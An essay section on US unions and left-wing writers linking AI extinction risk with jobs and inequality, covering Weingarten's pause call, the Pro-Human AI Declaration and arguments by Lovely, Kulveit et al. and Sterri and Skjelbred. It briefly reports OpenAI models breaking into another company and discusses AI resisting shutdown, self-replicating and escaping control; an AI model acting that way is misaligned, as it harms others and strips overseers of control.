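Weingarten's prohibition is narrower than the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, which would already cover today's models if the sponsors describe them accurately. She objects to systems that improve themselves "independently", so a company could keep using AI in its research as long as people made the decisions. Her version would allow current chatbots, but it would also be easier to evade, because a company might comply by having an engineer approve every change without understanding any of them.

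Her pause would be harder to apply than the bill's because somebody would have to decide which systems pose an existential risk, whereas the bill's relies on a measure of computing power.

### How Weingarten connects extinction with schools and work

Weingarten argues mainly that the public has not consented to the race to build more powerful AI. She says no company should decide on its own "how much risk humanity must accept". On this view, a teacher whose district buys a chatbot without asking the staff has the same complaint as a citizen whose life depends on a laboratory's safety tests, because someone else made the decision for them. She also says the race is going ahead with too little regard for workers' economic security, and that workers and communities should not bear the cost of the change. She adds that any teacher knows that being able to build something doesn't mean having the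 wisdom to do it.

A public that wanted cheaper medicine badly enough might vote to accept a dangerous AI system, but the system could still escape. Weingarten partly addresses this problem by also requiring verified safeguards.

She writes that commitments from the makers of frontier AI should be binding and independently verified, "as we already require of AI companies that serve ...". She was referring to a standard that her union, the AFT, had recently persuaded Microsoft to accept. Common Dreams reports that the agreement has ten legally enforceable protections. Microsoft may not train its models on student or teacher data, except for narrow safety and security purposes, and its tools must support human judgment rather than replace it.

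The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the agreement exempts general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, which schools use every day. Its protections apply only to districts that ask for them and expire after two years. If that account is right, the standard is weaker than Weingarten suggests. Even a strict version would be easier to enforce than a pause on frontier AI, because an auditor can check whether a company trained a model on a child's essays but not whether the model will stay under control.

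Weingarten also uses "existential" in two senses in the same text. Near the end she says that loose regulation and the hidden finances of the AI boom pose an "existential threat" to her members' retirement security. She had already said this in a September 15 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asking for an investigation of the industry's debts. She sent the letter on the day she spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) describes as an effort to make Congress move faster on AI.

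Her two demands could conflict, because a pause on the most powerful systems might cause the crash she fears for pensions. She could reasonably reply that a crash is better than extinction, or that the bubble will burst anyway and it would be better if it burst early. Either reply would mean telling teachers that their savings might suffer for the sake of safety, which she didn't do on December 1.

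### The companies that pay for the teachers' academy

The AFT's National Academy for AI Instruction opened in July 2025 to train 400,000 educators. AI companies are paying its five-year budget of $23 million. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site. "We went to them, they didn't come to us," Weingarten said of the companies. The union's executive council endorsed the academy in a resolution, and the AFT was to remain the academy's leading educational voice.

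In September 2025, two New York chapter leaders objected in *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (DeAngelis, 2025) that the academy had started with little input from ordinary members. One of them handed her the letter with a copy of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's critical book about OpenAI. Futurism's *Injury to One* mentioned the $23 million when it quoted Weingarten at the April event with Sanders. Weingarten told Education Week (2026) that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. She said they had been slower to accept the academy's standards on safety and privacy because they would have to change their products.

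The funding makes her December call a little more credible, because she risked annoying the companies that provide it. Someone who thinks warnings of extinction advertise AI could still find it suspicious that a union leader calls the technology world-changing while its makers pay for her training program. But a pause would stop the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are unlikely to pay for that message as advertising. Her risk was small, since the funding comes to $4.6 million a year, or about $2.45 for each AFT member, and she said in the same text that she was not walking away from companies willing to accept binding safeguards.

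### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Weingarten had agreed to a prohibition on some kinds of self-improving AI nine months earlier, when she signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Future of Life Institute, which also organized the 2023 and 2025 open letters, brought together religious, conservative, labor and progressive groups to write it. They finished it at a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Hardin (2026) announced it on March 4 in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*.

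The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. The strictest repeats the 2025 statement's demand to halt superintelligence development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Others would require an off-switch for powerful systems and bar companies from designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown.

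Most of the other principles are about problems that already exist or soon could. The signers oppose AI monopolies and bailouts, and want the gains from AI shared broadly. They say that decisions about how AI changes work need democratic support. They also want children protected from chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, AI-generated material labeled, and executives responsible for catastrophic harm prosecuted.

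The declaration uses the word "replace" to connect the two kinds of concern. Its preamble describes a "race to replace", in which machines take over from people as creators, counselors and caregivers, then in most jobs, and finally in decision-making. It adds that an "influential fringe" would like to replace humanity itself. This presents job loss and humanity's loss of control over its future as stages of one process. The framing is effective rhetoric, and it has some logic, because a society that hands most of its work and decisions to AI will find it harder to take them back. But loss of control could also come first, for example if a model escaped from a laboratory while nearly everyone still had a job.

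The declaration does not use the word "extinction". Its closest principle is one against "societal lock-in", under which AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". The usual definition of existential risk includes this kind of permanent loss of control as well as extinction. The declaration also never mentions unions, wages or collective bargaining. That probably made it easier for conservatives to sign, and the labor groups accepted a document with almost none of their usual demands.

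### Who signed for labor

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists three labor organizations as supporters: the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Weingarten and Jeffrey Bennett, SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, also signed as individuals. So did about a dozen SAG-AFTRA actors and local officials, including Erik Passoja, who had helped lead the union's technology committee in Los Angeles.

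An official can sign an open letter for personal reasons, but an organization that signs commits itself publicly. By signing, the teachers' and actors' unions officially backed a prohibition on superintelligence in March 2026, six months before Sanders and Casar proposed theirs. The Tech Institute's signature carries less weight. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, created the institute in 2021 to work on technology for the federation's unions, but the federation itself, which has 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, did not sign. Neither did the United Auto Workers, the Teamsters or the National Education Association, the other big teachers' union.

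The signatures are weaker evidence of belief than the demands would suggest. The signers agreed only with the "spirit" of the 33 principles, and any one of them could have been the reason for signing. An actor might have signed mainly because studios want to replace performers, and a teacher because of what chatbots do to children. SAG-AFTRA has an obvious interest in the principle that AI must identify itself as nonhuman. Of the three organizations, only the AFT has a leader who later made the case about extinction in her own words.

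AI safety groups have also signed labor documents. The Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI safety, joined the AFL-CIO, the AFT and the main union of state and local government employees in a letter to Congress published by the Economic Policy Institute. The letter appealed to the well-being of "our workers and communities". Each side seems willing to support demands that are not its own priority, as coalition members usually do, so signatures are a poor guide to what each group would fight for.

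### The AFL-CIO's documents

The AFL-CIO's own policy is the Workers First Initiative on AI, launched in 2025. According to the AFL-CIO, the initiative includes principles for employers and lawmakers, a program to educate and mobilize workers, and support for a task force that lobbies the states. Shuler said that AI must "benefit everyone, not just a select few at the top". Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts federation, described a future in which algorithms set brutal quotas and "digital overlords" watch workers at home.

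The press release calls for "worker-centered AI safety". To Hinton or Hubinger, AI safety means preventing systems from acting against their makers' wishes. In union documents, it is closer to workplace safety and covers surveillance, data security and machines that set a dangerous pace of work. The two groups can therefore demand AI safety together without noticing that they want different things.

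The release goes beyond work only once, when Lorena Gonzalez of the California federation, who co-chairs the task force, calls unregulated AI an "existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". The rest of her statement is about technology companies that harm workers without being accountable for it. She may well believe that AI could end humanity, but nothing in the agenda she endorsed addresses that possibility.

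When Shuler discusses AI, she usually focuses on jobs. At Georgetown University on October 30, 2025, she presented union contracts as workers' protection against AI, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO’s Shuler*. The following March, her federation sponsored a Washington conference on AI and displaced workers two days after the industry held its own event there, Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reported. By June she was making a friendlier case to employers, that unions could help power the AI economy, which the headline of Brady's *Can unions power the AI economy?* (2026) summed up as "We're your AI advantage". She and Weingarten were at the Pro-Human Assembly in September. But in October, *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), in the Swedish working-life magazine Arbetsvärlden, still described her as calling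 AI the biggest threat to jobs in a very long time.

At the April 16 press conference with Sanders, union leaders talked about work in language that can sound much like warnings about existential risk. Shuler called the rush to develop AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous", as an AI researcher worried about extinction might. According to Shapero, she had just explained that AI was "a worker's issue". Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union said, "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place", according to AFT. That amounts to a pause, but she was speaking at an event about jobs.

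Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s, which many union members blame for the loss of factory work. He said companies had promised shared prosperity then too. In Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, he calls for a 32-hour week and for the working class to get its "fair share" of the profits. Like Sanders in 2025, Fain wants a better division of what AI produces. His demands suggest that he doesn't expect AI to be uncontrollable.

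Weingarten said at the same event that a human being must be in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". She also asked why unions should have to deal with AI "contract by contract" when it was a national issue. Shuler had argued in October that contracts work, and for many purposes they do, since a union can bargain over whether a hospital replaces nurses. But no contract between a union and a school district can stop a laboratory in California from training a dangerous system. Weingarten was still talking about jobs and children in April, but she already thought contracts were too limited for the problem, which put her closer to demanding a national pause.

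### Builders and other workers

The AFL-CIO also has a practical reason to be cautious. Some of its unions want AI companies to build as much as possible, because data centers need electricians, plumbers and other construction workers. Hsu and Martin reported in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (September 2026) that the building trades were already benefiting from the boom, while other unions were looking for protection.

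The division has since become open. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes a partnership in which electrical workers and plumbers have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to oppose moratoriums on data center construction. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the flight attendants' union support the moratorium bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). Arria also found union members angry at leaders who had embraced AI.

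Arthur Wheaton, a labor specialist at Cornell University, told Bomey, "One loses, the other might gain." The difference between unions fairly closely follows the jobs their members do. An electrician is paid to build a data center whether or not the AI inside it replaces an accountant, and software cannot yet wire a building. A nurse or a professor gets no construction work and may have to compete with the AI. Union leaders have to answer to members who want work this year, though the building trades might change their minds if data centers cut the demand for offices or robots learn to do electrical work.

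These disagreements are not really about extinction. An electrician who believes that AI could kill everyone might still oppose a halt to construction because they think what matters is how companies use the computers. A ban on recursive self-improvement should divide unions less than a construction moratorium, because it would not directly cancel building projects. A full pause on frontier AI would be harder for the building trades to accept. Companies are building many of their new data centers to train and run bigger models, and some would probably cancel projects if the law stopped them from making those models. Weingarten's members work mostly in schools, hospitals and public offices, so her call for a pause threatened few of their jobs.

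The Teamsters want every robotaxi and self-driving truck to carry a "safety operator", a person who can take over, which would protect both jobs and human control. In frontier AI, an engineer who can shut a system down might protect everyone's life without protecting anyone's job. This may explain why unions find it natural to argue for human control over vehicles, grades and medical decisions but have said much less about human control over superintelligence.

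### What unions have spent on existential risk

Besides signing statements, unions can spend money on campaigns, use their bargaining power and refuse to endorse candidates. The table shows what some of them have done to back their positions on AI.

| Union or group | What it has done | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| AFT | Negotiated an agreement with Microsoft | Protection of student data and teachers' judgment |
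| AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration | 33 principles, including a halt to superintelligence |
| Nurses, professors and flight attendants | Backed the March moratorium bill | A halt to new data centers until Congress passes safeguards |
| AFL-CIO | Lobbied state legislatures | Limits on surveillance of workers and on automated health care decisions |
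| Teamsters | Campaigned against driverless vehicles | A human operator in each one |
| Electrical workers and plumbers | Formed a partnership with OpenAI and Blackstone | No moratoriums on data centers |

Unions come closest to using their political influence against existential risk when they support the moratorium bill, which would halt construction until Congress protects "the future of humanity", among other things. But the bill also promises union jobs and protection against displacement, which are reason enough for a union to back it.

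There is no public sign that any union has paid for a campaign about extinction or made an endorsement depend on a candidate's position on it. The Future of Life Institute paid for the advertising campaign of up to $8 million that began around the time of the declaration that some unions signed. Its advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. AI companies have given money to the AFT's academy.

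Unions have gone on strike when AI threatened their own members. Hollywood's screenwriters were on strike when the AFT's council passed its resolution in 2023, partly to win contracts that would stop studios from replacing them with AI or training it on their scripts. But a strike puts pressure on an employer, and AFT members work mainly for school districts, hospitals and governments, which do not build frontier models. So the lack of a strike over superintelligence is weak evidence that Weingarten doesn't mean what she says.

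The Microsoft agreement is better evidence of the union's priorities because the union was negotiating directly with a company that develops AI. The protections made public apply to schools. Weingarten could have asked Microsoft to support a halt to superintelligence, but Microsoft could easily have refused, and then children would not have had the school protections either.

Her union has other ways to pressure companies over matters outside its members' contracts. In 2018 the AFT stopped recommending Wells Fargo's mortgages to its members because the bank did business with gun makers and the National Rifle Association. Teachers' pension funds also own stock in big technology companies, so their trustees could vote for shareholder proposals on frontier AI. In September 2026 Weingarten asked the Treasury to investigate what AI debt could do to those pensions, but she doesn't appear to have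 asked the funds to use their votes.

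## How left-wing writers connect extinction with jobs and inequality

Politicians and union leaders who warn about both mass unemployment and extinction usually go no further than blaming the same rich men for both. Left-wing writers and a few academics explain the connection in more detail. Some say both dangers come from the same competition for profit. Others say that people who lose their work to AI also lose the power to resist it, that one law could deal with both dangers, or that anger over lost jobs could force governments to ban the most dangerous AI.

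### Competition for profit

Lovely (2024) made the first full version of the argument from competition in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. He complained that socialists wrote about discrimination and automation but had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone. He had ties to both the left and effective altruism. He had written an exposé of his former employer, the consulting firm McKinsey, but had also volunteered as an effective altruism organizer and received a one-time grant from one of the movement's funds. He admits that he used to be wary of people in the movement who focused on AI, because so much avoidable suffering was already happening.

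His argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies compete for profit and for the lead, and the fastest gain the most.
2. A machine that can do a person's job needs no wages, rest or union, so replacing workers pays.
3. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power, so a company that does a lot of it falls behind.
4. Other people bear most of the cost when workers lose their jobs or an AI system does serious damage.
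5. Companies will therefore replace workers and gamble with everyone's lives for the same reason, unless something outside the market stops them.

Lovely calls the gambling "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". An invented example shows how it can be profitable. Suppose a company can release a powerful AI system now or test it for another year. Releasing it now would earn the company an extra $100 billion. Everyone else would also gain $100 billion, after subtracting the wages of people who lose their jobs. But releasing it early has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of its annual output. The company's shareholders can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth.

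| Invented figures | Chance | Result for the company | Result for the whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 99% | Gains $100 billion | Gains $200 billion |
| Disaster | 1% | Loses $500 billion | Loses $30,000 billion |
| Average | | Gains $94 billion | Loses $102 billion |

With these figures, the company can expect to gain from hurrying unless the chance of disaster is above one in six, but the world as a whole can expect to lose if the chance is above about one in 150. If a rival is about to release a similar system, a company that waits gives up its profit and the world still runs nearly the same risk. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he did not think intentions mattered much under such pressure.

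The example also shows that a tax could compensate for job losses but not for the disaster, though greed may cause both. When an employer replaces a worker, much of what the worker loses becomes the employer's savings, which a government could tax to repay the worker. Nobody gains the $30 trillion that the disaster destroys, so there is nothing to tax, and after an extinction there would be nobody to repay.

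The industry's history gives the argument some support. In 2023 Google rushed out its chatbot Bard after Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, although Google employees had called Bard "a pathological liar". That summer OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team meant to work out how to control superintelligence within four years, but it disbanded the team a year later. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview with the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, Lovely cites a report that the team never got the computing power.

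The events of 2026 only partly fit this argument. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI's own rules might have required it to pause their development. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that by August the company was slowing its frontier work because of safety concerns. Two weeks later it released Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then said he hoped the whole industry would slow down and asked for mandatory safety rules. By then, OpenAI was getting more than three days of research output from its agents for every day of human work, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Competition evidently doesn't always stop a company from slowing down, but Pachocki would have less reason to ask for mandatory rules if he expected voluntary restraint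 to last.

Lovely conceded to Current Affairs that although capitalist competition had caused many of the recent dangerous practices, the deeper cause was competition in general, including between countries. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it secretly made biological weapons after signing a treaty against them, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Jacobin story ends by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity", which is too simple if a state laboratory would also rush. Nationalizing OpenAI would remove its shareholders, but it would still have rivals.

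Some of the people building AI also seem to want things other than money. Lovely cites Google co-founder Larry Page, who has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "sentimental nonsense", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, who thinks people should not resist being succeeded by machines. Lovely also describes a selection effect: among people who came to fear extinction from AI, the few who founded companies to build it anyway were unusually ambitious and willing to gamble. A tax on profits would do little to discourage someone who is building AI for glory.

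*Toward AI Realism*, a 2024 essay in the Marxist journal *Spectre*, argues that centering the story on famous executives, even as villains, hides the logic of capitalism and the labor of the millions of people who made AI possible. This is a fair criticism of Sanders's speeches. The essay agrees with Lovely that companies build large models to maximize profit, but it calls for judging AI's effects over months and years instead of speculating about centuries.

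Lovely also links job loss with extinction, arguing that the abilities that would make a machine an employer's ideal worker would also make it dangerous. It would be tireless, need no supervision and be able to do almost anything. It could run as millions of copies, some of them doing AI research and building better machines. He thinks that a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier than turning it off. On this view, people could lose control of AI because its owners refuse to turn it off, even if the machine never resists.

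The argument that the same AI abilities threaten both jobs and human survival holds only if companies are heading for AI that replaces people entirely. Jacobin has also published an article that denies they are. *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024) argues that AI is degrading work instead of abolishing it, as machinery has done since the Industrial Revolution, because employers use it to break jobs into parts that need less skill. For example, software that tells a warehouse worker which shelf to walk to makes the job worse, but it couldn't take control away from humans.

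AI has improved greatly since 2024, and both things may now be happening. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a September 2026 review of Lovely's book *Obsolete*, begins with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give a hard problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI. He still has his job, but they no longer treat him as an authority.

### Losing the power to refuse

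The engineer can still refuse to work, and if enough of his colleagues joined him, their employer would have to listen. Another argument is that AI will take this power away, and that people will then lose much more than their wages.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025) developed it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They are researchers concerned with AI safety, and they do not write for the left in particular, but their paper has connections with it. David Krueger, who sat on Sanders's April panel, is one of them. So is Deger Turan, whom Lovely had interviewed for Jacobin when Turan was president of the AI Objectives Institute, which looked at capitalism and AI together as systems that chase a narrow goal at everyone else's expense. Their argument has these steps:

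1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI will be able to fill more and more of these roles, and more cheaply.
3. Organizations that keep relying on people will lose to those that don't, so few can afford to hold back.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have fewer ways to make them do so.
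5. Humanity could therefore permanently lose control of its future without any machine ever rebelling.

When nurses strike, a hospital has to cancel operations. If machines could do the nursing, the hospital could carry on as normal during a strike. Lovely applied the same reasoning to dictatorships in his Current Affairs interview. Some fall because soldiers refuse to fire on civilians, but a dictator with robot soldiers would not face that risk.

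One objection is that retired people do no paid work and cannot strike, yet they can vote, and politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. But votes matter only because officials, judges, police officers and soldiers carry out the result. If AI did all of those jobs, whoever controlled the AI could ignore an election. The argument therefore holds for people who can still vote only if automation goes well past the point of mass unemployment.

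Countries that live on oil are a useful comparison. The Gulf monarchies have long depended more on oil than on taxing their people, and many of their citizens live well but have little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one as it grew rich. Much may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when the new money arrives.

Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies are nearly irreplaceable now but are trying to automate their own work. If they succeed, he warns them, "your leverage goes away first, then ours". He was writing about Google DeepMind's British employees, who had just voted to join a union because they objected to military uses of their work. They were considering "research strikes", in which they would hold back important improvements to Google's products while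 making small ones so that nobody noticed.

Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, in 2018 after thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. According to Fortune (2026), current and former employees say they have since lost much of this power because of cost-cutting, spending on AI, and layoffs across the industry. Lovely notes that Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with Israel, and that a letter from more than 600 employees in 2026 did not prevent a new deal with the Pentagon. This shows how quickly workers can lose bargaining power, but it is weak evidence that automation is the cause, because a weaker job market has the same effect. Even the 2018 victory was limited, because Palantir took over Maven.

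Workers don't always use their power for safety. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board, which had a legal duty to humanity and not to investors, fired Altman. The firing disrupted a planned sale of employees' stock that valued the company at $86 billion. The vast majority of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back. Their threat was one of the most successful uses of labor power in the industry's history, and it removed most of the board members who had tried to restrain the company. Lovely thinks AI workers can influence whether their employers sign a military contract, but he does not expect them to stop their employers from trying to replace human labor.

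### One law for both dangers

Many progressives want the public to decide about AI before it is too late to undo the results. In *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity*, an editorial published just after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data center bill, vanden Heuvel and Nichols (2026) discuss lost jobs, the power of billionaires and the future of humanity together. They complain that citizens are "locked out of the decision-making process" on all three. On its page for Lovely's book *Obsolete*, OR Books promises a plan for deciding AI's future democratically.

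The strictest form of this idea is public approval before release, which the March bill would require. Companies now decide for themselves what to release. Once millions of people and firms depend on a system, it is hard to withdraw, whether it causes unemployment or something worse. So a public body should examine each system first and refuse it if it poses either danger. Governments already require this kind of approval for medicines. They can also reject a technology that people have called unstoppable. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Lovely that facial recognition looked inevitable in 2018 and that many places had since banned it.

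Approval before release, as under the March bill, would come too late to prevent loss of control, so regulators would have to approve the training itself. Approval before release may also do little to protect jobs, because it may come too early. Inspectors can check whether a model helps people build weapons, but the number of jobs it destroys depends on how employers use it. One accounting firm might use a model to lay off half its staff, while another might use the same model to shorten everyone's workday. The British think tank IPPR wants workers to influence how their own employers adopt AI, starting with a requirement that employers tell workers when they use it. This would address layoffs like those at the first firm, but it would not stop a model from escaping a laboratory.

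Judging AI on both safety and employment could also weaken both tests. American senators regularly defend weapons programs the military no longer wants, because factories in their states make the parts. An agency applying both tests would face the same pressure, and a company could promise jobs in exchange for leniency on safety.

The two dangers also call for action by different levels of government. The Nation's editorial quotes Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who studies monopoly, warning that "we will be crushed if we block local power" to protect children, workers and consumers. A state can protect its own workers from automated firing, and a town can reject a data center. But a state ban on superintelligence would not make residents safer if a company built it in another state.

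Public approval may still be a good idea. One agency can deal with two largely unrelated problems, as the Food and Drug Administration does when it regulates both lettuce and heart valves. But the shared remedy shows only that the same voters might support one law against both dangers, not that the dangers are connected.

### Anger over lost jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, care less about whether the dangers are connected than about whether one can help to prevent the other. They were answering three philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had suggested that campaigners should use AI accidents to win support for a ban, and that preventing every small accident might leave the public complacent. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred would use unemployment:

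1. Humanity may survive only if governments ban advanced AI research for a long time.
2. They will enforce a ban only under strong and lasting public pressure.
3. Accidents may not create that pressure, because companies can dismiss a small one as a glitch and a very large one may come too late.
4. Rapid job loss would create it, because millions of people would suffer at once and labor movements can organize across borders.
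5. Campaigners should therefore turn anger over automation into a demand for a ban on the research.

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if AI replaces people slowly, they can find new work, governments can calm them with small concessions, and those who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not learning new skills. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. So in the short run, they say, it may make sense to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, including labor protections, taxes on the use of AI, and income payments such as a universal basic income.

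Sterri and Skjelbred's plan puts them in direct conflict with the progressives they need. Sanders wants a shorter week at full pay, and Casar wants to tax AI companies to create jobs for people who have lost theirs. Either policy would reduce the anger the plan relies on. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that nobody can lead a workers' revolt against AI after helping to advance it, so some campaigners would have to speed up automation while others organized the workers it harmed. They also admit that the plan, which they published in a philosophy journal, might defeat itself if people found out about it.

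They take the moral problem seriously, acknowledging that unemployed experts might turn to terrorism, mass layoffs might bring authoritarian governments to power, and tension between countries might raise the risk of war. Their main defense is that it is normally considered ethical for a firm to replace workers with machines if it treats the workers fairly, and that automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. But employers automate to save money, and the workers' suffering is a side effect. This plan depends on the suffering, which is supposed to make people demand a ban, and that is much harder to justify to the people who lose their jobs.

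Job losses would also weaken workers' bargaining power, because unemployed people cannot strike. If AI replaced 5 percent of workers, the rest could still shut down a country with a sympathy strike, but they might not feel threatened enough to do it. If it replaced 60 percent, nearly everyone would be angry, but far fewer people would have a job to walk out of. The plan therefore depends on a period when people are frightened enough to act and employers still need them, and nobody knows how long that period would last. Sterri and Skjelbred cite the Luddites as an example of anger over lost work, but the Luddites failed to stop the machines. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against them and made breaking machines punishable by death.

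Sterri and Skjelbred also expect unemployment to come before the greatest danger. They reason that investors will fund ever more powerful AI only if it earns money, so companies must sell systems that replace workers before they can afford to build ones that threaten humanity. The summer of 2026 is some evidence against this. OpenAI's models, though nowhere near able to end humanity, broke into another company when AI had not yet caused mass unemployment anywhere. The incidents also had a political effect that Sterri and Skjelbred doubted accidents could have. Sanders and Casar announced their ban about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, without waiting for a jobs crisis.

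Lovely wants a mass movement too, but he would not let people suffer first. His model in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* is the Nuclear Freeze, the American campaign of the early 1980s to stop building nuclear weapons. He credits it with reversing Ronald Reagan's position on arms control, but historians disagree about how much credit it deserves. Even so, hundreds of thousands of people marched to prevent a war that had not happened, though they could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

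### A ban or a share

Angry workers might not demand an end to the research, though Sterri and Skjelbred assume they would. Unions have often accepted new machines in return for money. In 1960, longshoremen on the American West Coast let their employers bring in machinery in exchange for paid early retirement and guaranteed pay for the remaining workers. When dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts struck in 2024, partly over automation, they won limits on automated equipment and a raise of about 62 percent over six years. Those limits apply to their own ports and don't stop anyone from developing new machines.

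Shawn Fain's demand for a 32-hour week is a similar claim, and much of the left agrees with him. Jacobin's July 2025 article *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* mentions *Gradual Disempowerment* among the predictions that were worrying people, but it proposes egalitarian policies to deal with job loss. A ban would also deprive workers of the higher wages, shorter hours or cheaper medicine that AI might bring if they could get a share of the benefits.

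The best reason to prefer a ban to a share of the gains is that the share may not last. In 1950 the United Mine Workers accepted machines in the coal mines in exchange for higher wages and a health and retirement fund. More than half of the mining jobs disappeared over the next decade or so, and the fund cut off many of the men who had lost them. The union could not force the mine owners to keep paying for people they no longer employed.

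In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a This Is Hell! interview about his cover story, Lovely described OpenAI's pledge to cap investors' returns at a hundred times their money and give the rest to its nonprofit, which would share it with the world. He said people had to take the company's word for it. In October 2025, his newsletter reported that regulators had agreed to let OpenAI drop the cap.

A worker who believed *Gradual Disempowerment* would have good reason to refuse a share of the profits and demand a ban. Workers can make an employer promise them a share today, but they may not be able to enforce that promise once the employer can do without them. Sterri and Skjelbred don't make this argument, and rely on anger where they could have relied on prudence. The argument also undermines their advice to wait until workers feel the pain, because workers are in the best position to win a ban while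 employers still need them.

Unions would also have to demand a ban that covers AI research as well as use. A worker who fears replacement wants to keep AI out of the office, but Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that a ban on using AI might let research continue while investors wait for the ban to end. A superintelligence that a company never sold would replace hardly anyone until it was too late. An international ban would also need China to join, where independent unions are illegal and the Communist Party controls the only legal federation. Chinese workers might be just as angry, but they would have no independent organization to represent them in the negotiations.

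Weingarten's path is the reverse of the one Sterri and Skjelbred describe, though one leader is weak evidence against their theory. She asked for a pause on frontier AI while her members still had their jobs, and she based her case much more on existential risk and the public's lack of consent than on unemployment.

### Where the two concerns separate

Whether people can control AI and who benefits from it are different questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

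| | Most people share the gains | A few owners keep the gains |
|---|---|---|
| People can control the AI | Many jobs may go, but people have an income and can change course | Obedient machines make their owners richer and harder to oppose |
| People cannot control the AI | Everyone gets a dividend until a system does something that nobody can stop | Workers lose first, and the owners lose later |

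Sharing ownership of a company does not make its machines controllable. Krueger's agent with slightly wrong goals would be no safer if the public held the shares. Public owners would have a better reason to be careful, since they would suffer all the harm from a disaster, but under Sanders's wealth fund they would also have a financial stake in the company's success.

Matthew Butterick is a writer and lawyer who found his own works in AI companies' training data. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, he argues that AI could gradually erode democracy even if it works exactly as its makers intend, because it only has to speed up the concentration of capital that is already under way. He thinks this could happen while most people's material lives improve. People might be well fed and entertained but have no way of removing those in charge.

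Lovely's thinking has moved toward the upper right of the table. His cover story was about companies risking extinction to make money. His book is less about whether machines will obey than about what they are for. In his April 2026 account of the book, he calls the attempt to replace human labor the "Obsoleting Project" and describes it as "an inequality engine" that turns capital into other people's unemployment. Lovely adds two problems to the technical problem of alignment and the question of what people should want AI to do. Competing companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and rival countries will push each other to hurry. He concludes that solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to deal with the project's dangers. It is not sufficient because the owners of an obedient machine could use it against everyone else, and not necessary because people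 could decide not to build the machine.

For most of the time he was writing, Lovely's main proposal was that governments should "build a pause button", the tools they would need to halt AI development if it became dangerous, but he later gave up on a pause. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, he welcomes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for something similar. He finds the idea inadequate, though, partly because he cannot see what it would mean to align machines that replace all labor "in a world ruled by despots and their imitators". A pause gives researchers time to make AI controllable but does not change who will own it.

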